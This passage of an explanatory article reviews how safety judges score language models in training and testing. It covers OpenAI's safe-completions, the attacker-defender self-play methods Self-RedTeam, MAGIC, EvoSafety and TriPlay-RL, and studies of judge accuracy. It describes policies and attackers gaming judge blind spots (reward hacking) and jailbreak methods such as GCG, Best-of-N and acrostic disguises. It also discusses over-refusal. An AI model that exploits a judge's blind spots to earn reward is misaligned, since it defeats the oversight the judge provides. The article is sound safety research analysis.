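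The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, two-thirds of them about illegal activity. Each model answered every prompt four times, for about 36,000 answers per model. A reasoning model acting as judge then classified the user's intent from the prompt alone, labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 4. The judge tended to be strict about intent, calling some arguably dual-use prompts malicious.

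The table gives the change from refusal training to safe-completions:

| User's intent | Matched pair: safety | Matched pair: helpfulness | Production pair: safety | Production pair: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Gain | Gain |
| Dual-use | Gain | Small gain | +9 percentage points | Gain |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of over 1 point | +10 percentage points | Large gain |

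The matched pair is the fairer test, and there safe-completions mainly made answers more helpful. Safety improved overall only on dual-use prompts, and it fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Much of GPT-5 Thinking's larger safety gain over o3 may therefore come from other differences between those two models. Even the matched pair doesn't isolate the formula's effect, because the researchers changed the imitation examples and the reward together.

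The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts also depends on the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, safety advice 2, and a useful alternative 3. A model that had learned to give bare refusals could gain a full point by adding safety advice. That may well be an improvement, but the reward was also designed to encourage this kind of answer.

The results on severity are more distinctive. The judge rated how harmful each answer was, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was, without seeing OpenAI's content policy. Unsafe answers from safe-completion models were more often of low or negligible harm. The shift towards milder harm also appeared when the researchers counted all answers, including safe ones, which suggests that the models had not simply added many mild violations to the same number of serious ones.

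A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risks, where the same question can come from a student or an attacker. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the matched pair, safe-completions left safety unchanged on these prompts and raised helpfulness by about half a point.

### How far people agreed

OpenAI also recruited human reviewers to compare the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. Between three and five people judged each pair of answers, without knowing which model had written which. They didn't see OpenAI's content policy and used their own judgement of what was safe.

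| | Refusal training (matched pair) | Safe-completions (matched pair) | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In the matched pair, the reviewers rated a third fewer answers "unsafe", the worst of four ratings, for the safe-completion model than for the other model. They gave that rating to half as many answers from GPT-5 Thinking as from o3. They also favoured the safe-completion models when asked which answer better balanced helping the user and avoiding harm.

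So people and the automated judge broadly agreed about which models were better. Agreement about individual answers would be much stronger evidence, but Yuan and colleagues give no figure for it. A judge and a group of people can rank two models in the same order while disagreeing about hundreds of their answers. If the disagreements are mostly about one style of answer, a policy in training could exploit that style without changing the ranking. The reviewers had a good record on knowledge work, but that doesn't mean they could tell whether a technical answer would help someone build a weapon.

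### What happens when a judge is wrong

An error in either score changes the reward. If the safety judge scores an answer too high by some amount, the reward rises by that amount times $h$. Safety errors therefore matter most for very helpful answers, which include the ones that would help an attacker most. In the email example, the too-detailed answer deserves a safety score of 0.5. If the judge gives it 0.7, its reward rises to 0.63, which is higher than the useful refusal's reward.

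An error in the helpfulness score is multiplied by $s$, so it mainly affects which safe answers the policy learns to prefer. If the helpfulness judge overrated headings and bullet points, as GPT-4o did in Su's experiment, the policy could learn to give long, neatly formatted refusals that were no more useful than short ones.

A blind spot in the judge is more dangerous. Suppose the judge gives a certain style of harmful answer a 0 when it detects the problem and a 1 when it doesn't, and that these answers have a helpfulness score of 0.9. If the judge detects fewer than one in three of them, their average reward will be higher than the useful refusal's 0.6. If detected answers received −1 instead, as in TriPlay-RL's three-level reward, the judge would need to detect only about one in six to bring their average below the refusal's. A judge could detect 95% of harmful answers overall and still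 detect fewer than one in six of those written in one unusual style.

It is hard to know whether GPT-5's judges had blind spots like this. Unlike the rule-based rewards paper, Yuan and colleagues' paper gives no accuracy figure for the training judges, and it doesn't measure whether the judges became less accurate as the policy changed.

The main tests also rely on a model judge that applies OpenAI's content policies, much as the safety judge did in training. A response that exploits a gap in those policies, or a weakness that OpenAI's models share, could therefore score well in both training and testing. The severity ratings are a partial check on policy gaps because the judge that assigned them didn't see the policies. The human reviewers are a better check because they didn't use the policies or share the models' weaknesses, but they covered only illegal activity.

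Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, had already made a broader version of this objection to the earlier method. During training, a model judges a model's outputs, and people check the results only afterwards, so a mistake in the initial set-up can become entrenched and grow. Mowshowitz thought the human checks would catch some failures, but roughly the same ones that other methods already caught. The objection applies equally to safe-completions, which kept the model judges and gave them finer distinctions to make.

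### How OpenAI uses the method now

OpenAI has kept safe-completions in its later models. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a "Safe Completions" section, but that section covers tests, not the reward, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI still multiplies the two scores.

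The main measure in that section is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. A bare refusal would normally pass, so a model could score well by refusing everything. To guard against this, OpenAI also plots how safely models handle harmful requests against how helpful they are on legitimate ones. It reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in this comparison, with fewer needless refusals and less moralising.

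The tests now also cover the actions a model takes as an agent, and conversations about self-harm or violence in which the user's intent is clear only when the messages are read together. Limits on subjects such as eating disorders and sexual content are stricter for users under 18. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk.

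These changes make the decision depend on the user again. The same answer may be good for one person and unsafe for another, so a judge now needs the earlier conversation, and sometimes information about the user, to score it correctly. The judge can therefore be wrong in more ways than when it could compare an answer with a fixed list of forbidden details.

OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test data change over time, and that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones. A higher score on a newer card could reflect a safer model, a more lenient judge or an easier set of prompts. Only testing both models on the same version of the test, as the card does for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, can distinguish a safer model from a change in the judge or prompts.

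## TriPlay-RL: a judge trained alongside attacker and defender

The systems described so far train on requests collected in advance. Other research adds a second model, the attacker, which rewrites harmful requests to make a harmful answer more likely. The policy, here called the defender, learns to answer the rewritten requests safely, and the attacker then trains against the improved defender. A judge decides which model wins each exchange.

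Most of these systems keep the judge fixed. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) also update the judge, arguing that safety depends too much on context for any fixed judge to stay reliable. These updates would have to solve the problem seen in the fixed-judge systems.

### Safety as a game

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. Half of the starting requests are harmless, and the attacker rewrites some of these to look suspicious, so a defender that refuses everything loses points. WildGuard, an open safety classifier, labels whether each request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender earns points for harmless answers and for refusing only harmful requests.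 The attacker loses whatever points the defender gains in these two ways.

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. In the proof, the judge gives an unsafe answer −1 and a safe one at least 0, and a plain refusal always counts as safe. The argument is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that, at equilibrium, the defender gives an unsafe answer to some request.
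2. The attacker could send only that request, which would hold the defender's average reward to −1. At equilibrium the attacker must already be doing at least that well.
3. The defender could refuse everything and earn at least 0.
4. The defender would therefore gain by switching, so this was not an equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. The theorem also shows only that the defender is safe "as judged by a reward model", so a harmful answer that the judge rates as safe counts as safe throughout the proof.

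The game won't expose harmful answers that the judge misses either. The defender is rewarded for them as if they were safe and the attacker loses points, so training steers the attacker away from the requests that produce them. Training also steers the attacker toward requests that cause false alarms, because the attacker is rewarded when the judge labels a harmless answer harmful. Both players can therefore game the judge, the defender through missed harmful answers and the attacker through false alarms.

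Training the attacker has clear benefits. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, but no tactic exceeded 30% when the defender was trained too. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks soon looked almost perfect in training but did worse on new tests.

### Refusals in MAGIC

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, give the two roles to separate models and train them alternately with GRPO. The judge is Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from the makers of the Qwen models. It scores harm and also checks for refusals. With the paper's settings, the defender's reward works out as follows:

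| Original request | Plain refusal | Safe answer that isn't a refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +1.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless | +0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |

For a harmful request, a plain refusal scores one point higher than safe guidance, unless the judge classifies the guidance as a refusal. OpenAI's safe-completions and TriPlay-RL instead reward safe guidance more than a plain refusal.

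The second row keeps the defender from refusing too much. Wen and colleagues also trained a defender without an attacker, using plain harmful requests. It complied with only 49.6% of harmless requests worded to look like attacks, compared with 99.2% for the original model and 96.8% for the full method.

### What other judges make of the results

Both teams considered whether the defender had only learned to score well with its judge. Liu and colleagues trained a second defender with Qwen3Guard in place of WildGuard. With WildGuard as the test judge, the second defender still beat the WildGuard-trained one on 8 of 11 safety measures. If the first defender had been gaming WildGuard heavily, it should have had the advantage on this test. The gains also appeared with test judges not used in training, though some were small. Under one series of multi-turn attacks scored by GPT-4o, the attack success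 rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) fell only from 88% to 80% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Wen and colleagues later tested the publicly released version of that model with Qwen3Guard as the judge. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, they confirmed most of the improvement on requests disguised by known attack methods. They saw almost no improvement on DAN, a collection of attack prompts found online. The figure was 32.7% before training and 32.3% after, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. This isn't conclusive, because the released model may differ from the one in the final paper and Wen and colleagues were testing a rival method.

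Their own results raise a similar question. Qwen3Guard supplied MAGIC's reward and also scored most of its tests. To check it, Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o score the original model's answers to HarmBench's plain requests, and the two judges found nearly the same attack success rate. But that check used answers from before training. Figures elsewhere in the paper allow the same comparison for the trained models:

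| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success, Qwen3Guard | Attack success, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| After Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| After MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |

The two judges' results were similar before training but differed widely after it. MAGIC made the model safer by both measures, but the estimated reduction in harmful answers was more than 90% with Qwen3Guard and about half with GPT-4o.

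Wen and colleagues say that GPT-4o's six-point scale makes it the more rigorous judge. That doesn't explain the gap well, because they counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave it the maximum score, which should have made GPT-4o more lenient. The tests may also have processed the answers differently, since Qwen3Guard read at most the first 512 tokens (word fragments) of each answer.

Judge gaming is another possible explanation. It can't rely only on quirks of Qwen3Guard, because Self-RedTeam trained against WildGuard and shows a gap of similar size. The two classifiers may share a weakness that training against either one exploits. Someone would have to read the disputed answers to find out which judge was right.

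### An attacker that games the judge

*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describes EvoSafety, an example from the attacker's side. EvoSafety leaves the model it protects unchanged. It trains a small helper model to write a safety message that goes before each request, and trains an attacker against the two models together. Qwen3Guard gives the attacker a reward of 1 for an unsafe answer, ½ for a controversial one and 0 for a safe one.

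When this score was the attacker's only reward, it kept rising during training while the rewritten requests gradually lost their original meaning. One original request was for someone's social security number, and the attacker's final version contained only rules for formatting the reply. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the attacker overfitting to the judge, which gave high scores even when the requests did not reliably produce harmful answers.

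That would mean the attacker is exploiting the judge's false alarms. The rising and falling curves don't prove this, because they would look the same if the answers really were harmful but unrelated to the original request. In that case the judge would be right, and the reward would be failing to require that answers relate to the request.

The fix covers both possibilities. EvoSafety pays the attacker only if the rewritten request is similar enough in meaning to the original:

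$$R_A = \mathbb{1}[\text{similarity} > \tau] \times R_{\text{judge}}$$

The first factor is 1 when the similarity exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. With this rule, the attacker's average success rate was 92.8% when judged by Qwen3Guard and 86.3% when judged by GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. The gap between the two judges was larger for several attacks that had never trained against Qwen3Guard, so little sign remained that the attacker had overfit to Qwen3Guard in particular.

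The rule blocks one way of gaming the judge and leaves the judge as it was. TriPlay-RL tries to correct the judge itself.

### One round of TriPlay-RL

Tan and colleagues, at Peking University and the company Qiyuan Tech, start all three roles from copies of the same Qwen3 model. They ran the method with models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters (4B, 8B and 14B). The only starting data are 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, which nine rewriting techniques turn into 1,800 starting prompts. Each round then updates one model at a time, using GRPO:

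1. The attacker trains for 200 steps. It earns more when its rewritten requests succeed against several different models, including the current defender. It earns a bonus for keeping the original meaning, as decided by a separate model, and pays a penalty for repeating earlier attacks.
2. The defender trains for 50 steps on requests from the newest attacker. The judge sorts each of its answers into one of three classes, which sets the reward.
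3. The judge trains for 50 steps on the requests and answers that the other two have produced, with labels from a vote among other models.

The improved judge then supplies the rewards for the next round.

The defender's reward is −1 for a harmful answer, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a safe and helpful answer. For example, if someone asks how to get into a partner's phone, "I can't help with that" scores 0. An answer that declines but discusses the worry behind the request and suggests better ways to deal with it scores +1.

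GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so the same three reward values can encourage plain refusals early in training and discourage them as the defender improves. Suppose that an early group of eight answers contains six harmful ones and two refusals. The average reward is −0.75, and each refusal gets an advantage of +1.73, so training strongly encourages refusing. A later group might contain six helpful answers and two refusals. The average is then +0.75, and each refusal gets −1.73, so training favors helpful answers over refusals.

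This depends on the judge telling all three classes apart. The reward is wrong by two points if the judge mistakes a harmful answer for guidance, and by one point if it mistakes a refusal for guidance. The second error also removes the defender's incentive to do more than refuse. The judge's instructions tell it to assess the answer, not the request, and to explain its assessment before giving a label. They define guidance loosely, as answering "in a positive way" and steering the user somewhere safe, so a stock lecture on good behaviour might meet the definition without helping the user.

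### Letting several models vote

Models label the judge's training data in two stages, with no hand labeling. First, several safety models of different kinds decide by majority vote whether an answer is safe. Then several "utility experts", models that assess usefulness, complete the three-way label by separating plain refusals from useful guidance. The paper's appendix includes the prompts for two safety models, Octopus-SEval and Meta's Llama Guard 3.

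Voting helps when the models make different mistakes. If three models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as a single model.

Voting can also make labels less reliable. If each model is right only 40% of the time on an unusual style of answer, the majority is right just 35.2% of the time, even when the models' errors are independent. Voting helps only where most of the models are already right, and a defender in training may well end up producing answers that most of them misjudge. The method therefore depends heavily on how often different judges share blind spots.

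The voting models also limit how much the judge can learn. Tan and colleagues describe no updates to them, so they act as a fixed judge behind the trained one. Updating the trained judge teaches it how these models would label the latest answers, but can't teach it about a kind of harm that most of them overlook.

### The reported gains

All three judges became more accurate on a test set of 3,000 answers:

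| Model size | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 48.2% | 56.2% | 15% |
| 8B | 54.9% | 64.3% | 21% |
| 14B | 97.0% | 98.2% | 40% |

After training, the 4B judge was still wrong on almost 44% of the answers, where random guessing among three equally common labels would be wrong on two thirds. The 14B judge was almost perfect before training. Tan and colleagues don't explain the large jump in accuracy between 8B and 14B. They also don't break the errors down by type, so a wrong label could mean that the judge missed a harmful answer or just that it mistook a refusal for guidance.

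The defenders improved at every size. After ten rounds, the attack success rate against the 14B defender had fallen from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench 2024, a test based on government regulations and company policies, and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench, another public test. Scores in coding, science, mathematics and instruction-following stayed about the same.

The smaller defenders became safer even though their judges did poorly on the test set. Perhaps those judges separated harmful from harmless answers fairly well and mostly confused refusals with guidance. Or their errors may have been close to random, which would slow learning without sending it in the wrong direction.

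The attackers improved too. Over 16 rounds, the 14B attacker's success rate rose from 21.84% to 67.75% against Qwen3-8B and from 60% to 90% against a small Nvidia model. GPT-5.2 judged these attacks but supplied no reward in training, so the attacker can't have achieved its gains just by fooling the judge it trained with. The paper doesn't specify which judge scored the defenders.

Zhang and colleagues provide an outside test of the defence, using attacks that had all succeeded against undefended models (a starting success rate of 100%). TriPlay-RL cut the success rate to 19.92% on average, the best result of any existing defence they tried, and EvoSafety cut it to 11.62%. The comparison may favour EvoSafety, because the judge, Qwen3Guard, had also supplied its training reward. The result is still good evidence that what TriPlay-RL's defender learned works outside its own training.

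None of these tests measures over-refusal. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC include harmless requests in training, but TriPlay-RL's starting requests are all harmful. Giving refusals a lower reward than guidance may have prevented the kind of collapse Wen and colleagues saw when they trained on harmful requests alone, but scores on mathematics and coding problems can't show whether it did, because those problems don't sound dangerous.

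### An easier test than it looks

To build the judge's test set, Tan and colleagues took requests from four publicly available safety tests and had Qwen3-8B write three answers to each request: a helpful and safe one, a harmful one and a refusal. Each answer's first label was the type that the model had been told to write. A second method then labelled the answers, and they kept only those whose two labels matched. After a further check by experts, 3,000 answers remained.

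The paper calls the second method "a secure multi-party computation system" and doesn't explain it. The term normally refers to a cryptographic technique that lets several parties compute a result without revealing their data to one another, so readers can't tell from it how anyone decided whether an answer was harmful.

Keeping only matching labels removes many mistakes, such as cases where Qwen3-8B was told to write a harmful answer but wrote a harmless one. It also removes borderline answers, because two methods are most likely to disagree on them. Suppose a judge is right on 98% of clear answers and 60% of borderline ones, and a quarter of all answers are borderline. Its overall accuracy is 88.5%, but if the filter removes the borderline answers, the same judge scores 98%.

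The test is even easier because the instructions asked for long, detailed helpful and harmful answers but a brief refusal, so a judge can tell some of the labels from length alone. Real answers often mix these types. A defender under attack may open with a refusal and then provide part of what the user wanted, or include one dangerous detail in otherwise sensible advice.

Because the test set's labels stay the same, it can show whether updates have made the judge worse at ordinary cases, and they evidently haven't. But judge gaming would appear in the defender's later answers, and an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote all the test answers, so the test set doesn't measure the judge's accuracy on what the defender writes in round ten.

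### Does updating the judge prevent gaming?

Tan and colleagues say that their judge "demonstrates strong resistance to reward hacking", but their experiments don't test this. Their ablations, which remove parts of the system to see what they contribute, all concern the attacker. One removes the extra models that the attacker trains against. Another removes the repetition penalty, the training of the defender and judge, or both.

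Without training for the defender and judge, the diversity of the attacks fell from 0.588 to 0.156 (higher is more varied). The attacker also became better against an easy target and worse against a harder one. This supports training the models together, but because the experiment stopped updating the defender and judge at the same time, the benefit could have come entirely from training the defender.

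A direct test would run the whole method twice, once with the judge frozen after the first round and once with it updated as usual. People, or at least a reference judge unrelated to the voting models, would then label both defenders' answers from each round. If updating works, misses should become more common with the frozen judge and stay rare with the updated one.

Without such a test, there are reasonable arguments for and against updating the judge. A frozen judge never learns from the answers that fool it, so it may accept more and more of them, as in Wang's mathematics experiment. Suppose TriPlay-RL's judge passes harmful answers written as fiction. The defender learns to write more of them, and they enter the judge's next batch of training data. If most of the voting models label them harmful, the judge learns to reject them. Tan and colleagues also train the judge on answers from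 throughout the process, not just the newest ones. Keeping old data was the most effective choice when Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi repeatedly retrained a reward model.

The case against starts from the same example. If most of the voting models accept the fiction as safe, the judge receives many wrong labels for answers in the style the defender now prefers. A judge that had been unsure about such answers becomes confident that they are safe, and the next round of training pushes the defender further toward that style. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that errors "may be amplified over iterations" and that high-stakes uses would need outside checks. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes the same pattern more generally, saying that a policy and its judge often come to share blind spots instead of removing them.

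Starting all three roles from the same model could make this worse, since the attacker, defender and judge begin with the same gaps in knowledge. Tan and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test different starting models. They also have no way to control how fast each model improves, and they warn that training could become unstable if one gets too far ahead.

Updating the judge also creates problems unrelated to its errors. Liu and colleagues' theorem, already limited, assumes one fixed scoring rule. When the judge changes every round, the proof no longer applies to the process as a whole, and Tan and colleagues offer no replacement. The defender's rewards also become hard to compare between rounds, much like the scores in OpenAI's successive system cards.

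On this evidence, updating the judge is worth trying when the labels come from a source more reliable than the judge that makes different mistakes. The quality of that source matters more than the updating itself. TriPlay-RL's voting models may be such a source, but Tan and colleagues never report how accurate the vote was on the defender's answers.

### Other co-trained judges

Co-trained judges differ mainly in where their corrections come from. Tan and colleagues cite Cooper, a 2025 method that trains a policy and its reward model together and uses a rule-based checker to keep correcting the reward model. This kind of checker suits tasks whose answers software can verify, such as mathematics. No comparable program can decide whether advice is dangerous, so TriPlay-RL has to rely on other models' judgments.

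URPO, also from 2025, goes further and uses one model to both write the answers and score them. This simplifies training, but every update to the policy also changes the judge, and the two can't be frozen or checked separately. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a single model could play all three roles. They expect trouble because training a model to attack would probably weaken its own safety, and training it to defend could make it a worse attacker. Self-RedTeam combines the attacker and defender in one model with some success, but its judge remains separate.

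## Safety judges checked against human labels

TriPlay-RL's largest judge scored 98% on a test that left out borderline answers. Results are usually worse and vary widely when researchers include such answers and compare judges with people. One classifier caught 97% of harmful answers in one study and 56% in another.

### How to validate a judge

A sound check has four steps:

1. Researchers collect answers like those the judge will have to score, including borderline ones.
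2. Several people label each answer without seeing the judge's verdict or one another's labels.
3. The researchers measure how often these people agree.
4. They settle on one label per answer, by vote or discussion, and count the judge's misses and false alarms separately.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how tense and language affect the safety of models, checked its judge against human labels. Two safety experts labelled 270 answers and agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. The judge matched the human labels on 234 answers, missed 26 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 10 as harmful.

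The judge missed 26 of roughly 195 harmful answers, or about 13%, where the total of 195 is implied by its precision of 94.4%. The paper reports that it misses about one violation in ten because it divides the 26 misses by all 270 answers. Dividing by all the answers also makes the 10 false alarms look rarer than they were, at 3.7% instead of about 13% of the harmless answers.

HAJailBench (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is a larger dataset for this kind of check, with 11,100 human-labelled exchanges covering many attacks and models.

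### Why accuracy can mislead

Overall accuracy says little about misses when harmful answers are rare. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, compared eight judges on 1,040 answers from two older Llama models. The requests came from GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. The first author labelled every answer and found only 48 harmful. Here are four of the judges, next to an imaginary one that passes everything:

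| Judge | Misses (of 48 harmful) | False alarms (of 992 harmless) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary judge that passes everything | 48 | 0 | 95.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 92.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 96.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 97.8% |

OpenAI Moderation missed almost three-quarters of the harmful answers and was still 92% accurate, though that is less accurate than the imaginary judge. The HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 had nearly the same accuracy, but the HarmBench classifier missed seven times as many harmful answers. In training, each miss would reward the policy for a harmful answer.

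### One judge, different answers

The HarmBench classifier did much better in a check by Yang Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, which used 596 answers from HarmBench. Three people had labelled each answer, and the majority decided. The published rates imply that 270 of the answers were harmful and 326 harmless:

| Judge | Misses (of 270) | False alarms (of 326) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
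|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 7 | 52 | 0.835 | 0.974 | 90.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 95 | 41 | 0.810 | 0.648 | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 223 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.174 | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 254 | 2 | 0.889 | 0.059 | 57.1% |

The classifier missed very few harmful answers but flagged 16% of the harmless ones. The other three judges are general-purpose models with a short grading prompt, and two of them missed most of the harmful answers. Qwen2.5-7B had a precision of 0.94 but labelled only 50 answers harmful. A policy trained against it would usually receive no penalty for a harmful answer.

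Yang Gao recommends dedicated classifiers over general models for this work. The evidence is fairly weak, because the general models were small and nobody had tuned their prompt. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, GPT-4o, a general model given written criteria for harm, agreed most closely with the human labels (kappa 0.81). The 596 answers may also make the HarmBench classifier look better than it is, since they come from the set its developers built to validate it.

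Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested judges on answers that were much harder to judge. They put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models in five ways, ranging from asking directly to attacks that try thousands of variations. People then labelled 6,642 of the answers that StrongREJECT, another trained judge, had scored as harmful. Only 1,437 of these (22%) were harmful according to the human labels, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and not harmful.

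The researchers then ran four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. They looked at three changes that could make a judge less accurate:

- Attacks can produce odd text unlike anything the judge has learned from. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.
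- Different models write in different styles. When the requests were direct, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of Gemma-27B's. It had been right about 90% of the answers in Yang Gao's check.
- Some subjects are harder to judge than others. Average accuracy was 57% over all the requests (the paper also gives 53%) and 70% on the easiest 41. Some of that rise is automatic, because the researchers chose the 41 by how accurate the judges were on them.

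StrongREJECT had already removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so these results don't mean that safety judges are no better than a coin flip on ordinary answers. The filtering probably explains much of the 45% figure. Odd text from attacks can't explain it, because the figure came from direct requests. The study also can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the answers it judged harmless.

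Training favours the answers that the judge passes, so a judge's accuracy on a random sample may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers it ends up rewarding. To check the judge on those answers, people would have to label the ones with the highest rewards.

The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers, so it has many chances to trigger a false alarm. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms, and the lowest afterwards.

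The study also casts doubt on voting, which TriPlay-RL uses to label its judge's training data. One of the four judges was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong. For some requests, the judges' unanimous verdicts were wrong on nearly every answer.

### Refusals, partial help and safe guidance

Most of these checks use two labels, harmful and harmless. The judges in safe-completions and TriPlay-RL also have to tell a plain refusal from useful guidance. Soft refusals, partial help and answers that open with an apology are hard to assign to a single label.

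An opening refusal can mislead people as well as judges, though it doesn't make the harmful text after it any safer. Two annotators working with Yang Gao labelled 80 answers that contained harmful text inside harmless framing. They disagreed about five, and in two of those an opening refusal had misled one annotator.

Answers that help only partly are harder to label. Schwinn and colleagues gave their labellers a five-point scale on which a score of 3 or more counts as harmful. Level 2, "indirect refusal", includes answers that give incomplete information, and level 3, "partial compliance", includes answers that give incomplete instructions. The cutoff between harmless and harmful therefore falls between two levels whose definitions overlap.

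The largest comparison with three labels is *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of 21 open models. Two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, sorted more than 7 million answers into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. The judges agreed closely with each other on over-refusal, with a kappa of 0.847 and a correlation of 0.990.

The two judges agreed much less about how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, where the correlation was 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B, this rate was 0.11% according to the Llama judge and 1.12% according to the Qwen judge. The judges disagreed mainly about answers with partial disclaimers, indirect help or an opening safety warning. Correlations can be unstable when rates are this close to zero, but the Qwen judge's rate was still about ten times the Llama judge's.

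For most of their analysis, Al Hasan and Biswas merged refusals and safe compliance into a single "safe" label. They say the judges agreed substantially more on borderline answers with two labels than with three, but they give no figure for agreement on two. Merging can't have solved the main problem, because the rate with the 0.356 correlation already uses the merged label. Judges no longer have to decide whether a soft refusal is a refusal, but they can still disagree about whether partial help is harmful.

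This second argument matters more for training, since TriPlay-RL's reward is furthest off when the judge takes a harmful answer for guidance.

The audit doesn't establish which of its judges was better. One author inspected 50 answers on which the judges disagreed, and the paper reports that this author agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. Those numbers can't both be right, because a person can agree with at most one of two conflicting labels, so the two counts should total at most 50.

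Another option is to ask about refusal and safety separately, so that an answer can count as both a refusal and unsafe. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, did this with six judges and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two raters. As in the larger audit, the judges agreed more about refusals than about harm. On requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, alpha was 0.90 for whether the answer was a refusal and 0.60 for whether it was safe.

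### Regulated advice and Chinese-language questions

The same six judges did far worse on advice in regulated fields such as finance and on automated decisions such as predicting a credit score. Their raw agreement on safety was 74%, but alpha was −0.04, which is no better than chance. Raw agreement was high only because most of the judges labelled nearly everything safe.

The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of the answers unsafe, with the explanation that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. It seems to have applied a different standard rather than made a mistake, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels to show which standard people would prefer. Other disagreements are harder to justify. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled one answer safe in English but its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, which the English version also lacked.

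*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safety classifiers in Chinese on about 35,000 answers to risky requests. The requests were disguised using methods such as role-play, translation and splitting a request into pieces. Recall ranged from 23% to 64%.

WildGuard, which supplies the reward in Self-RedTeam, had the lowest recall, missing 77% of the unsafe answers. It was still 82% accurate because about 80% of all the answers were safe. Qwen3Guard, the judge in MAGIC, has an in-between label for unclear cases. Counting that label as unsafe rather than safe raised the share of unsafe answers it caught from 45% to 60%, but also raised its false alarms from 7% to 15% of safe answers. Disguised Chinese requests are an unusually hard test, so these rates don't carry over directly to either system's training.

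Some requests asked for acrostics, in which the first characters of the lines spell out a message. None of the seven classifiers caught more than about a quarter of the unsafe acrostic answers, and a majority vote among judges like these would also miss most of them.

People did only part of the labelling. Three language models labelled each answer, and a fourth reviewed any disagreement. Three experts then checked 20% of the unanimous cases and up to 80% of the most disputed ones. Answers that remained unclear got the label "disputed", and Yang and colleagues left them out when they scored the classifiers. The reference labels could therefore contain errors that the labelling models share, especially where they all agreed.

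### How long a judge stays accurate

A judge that passes a check today may do worse on next year's models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using judges of correctness, not safety. Each judge learned to pick the right answer from a pair written by the same model, one right and one wrong. They trained the judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones.

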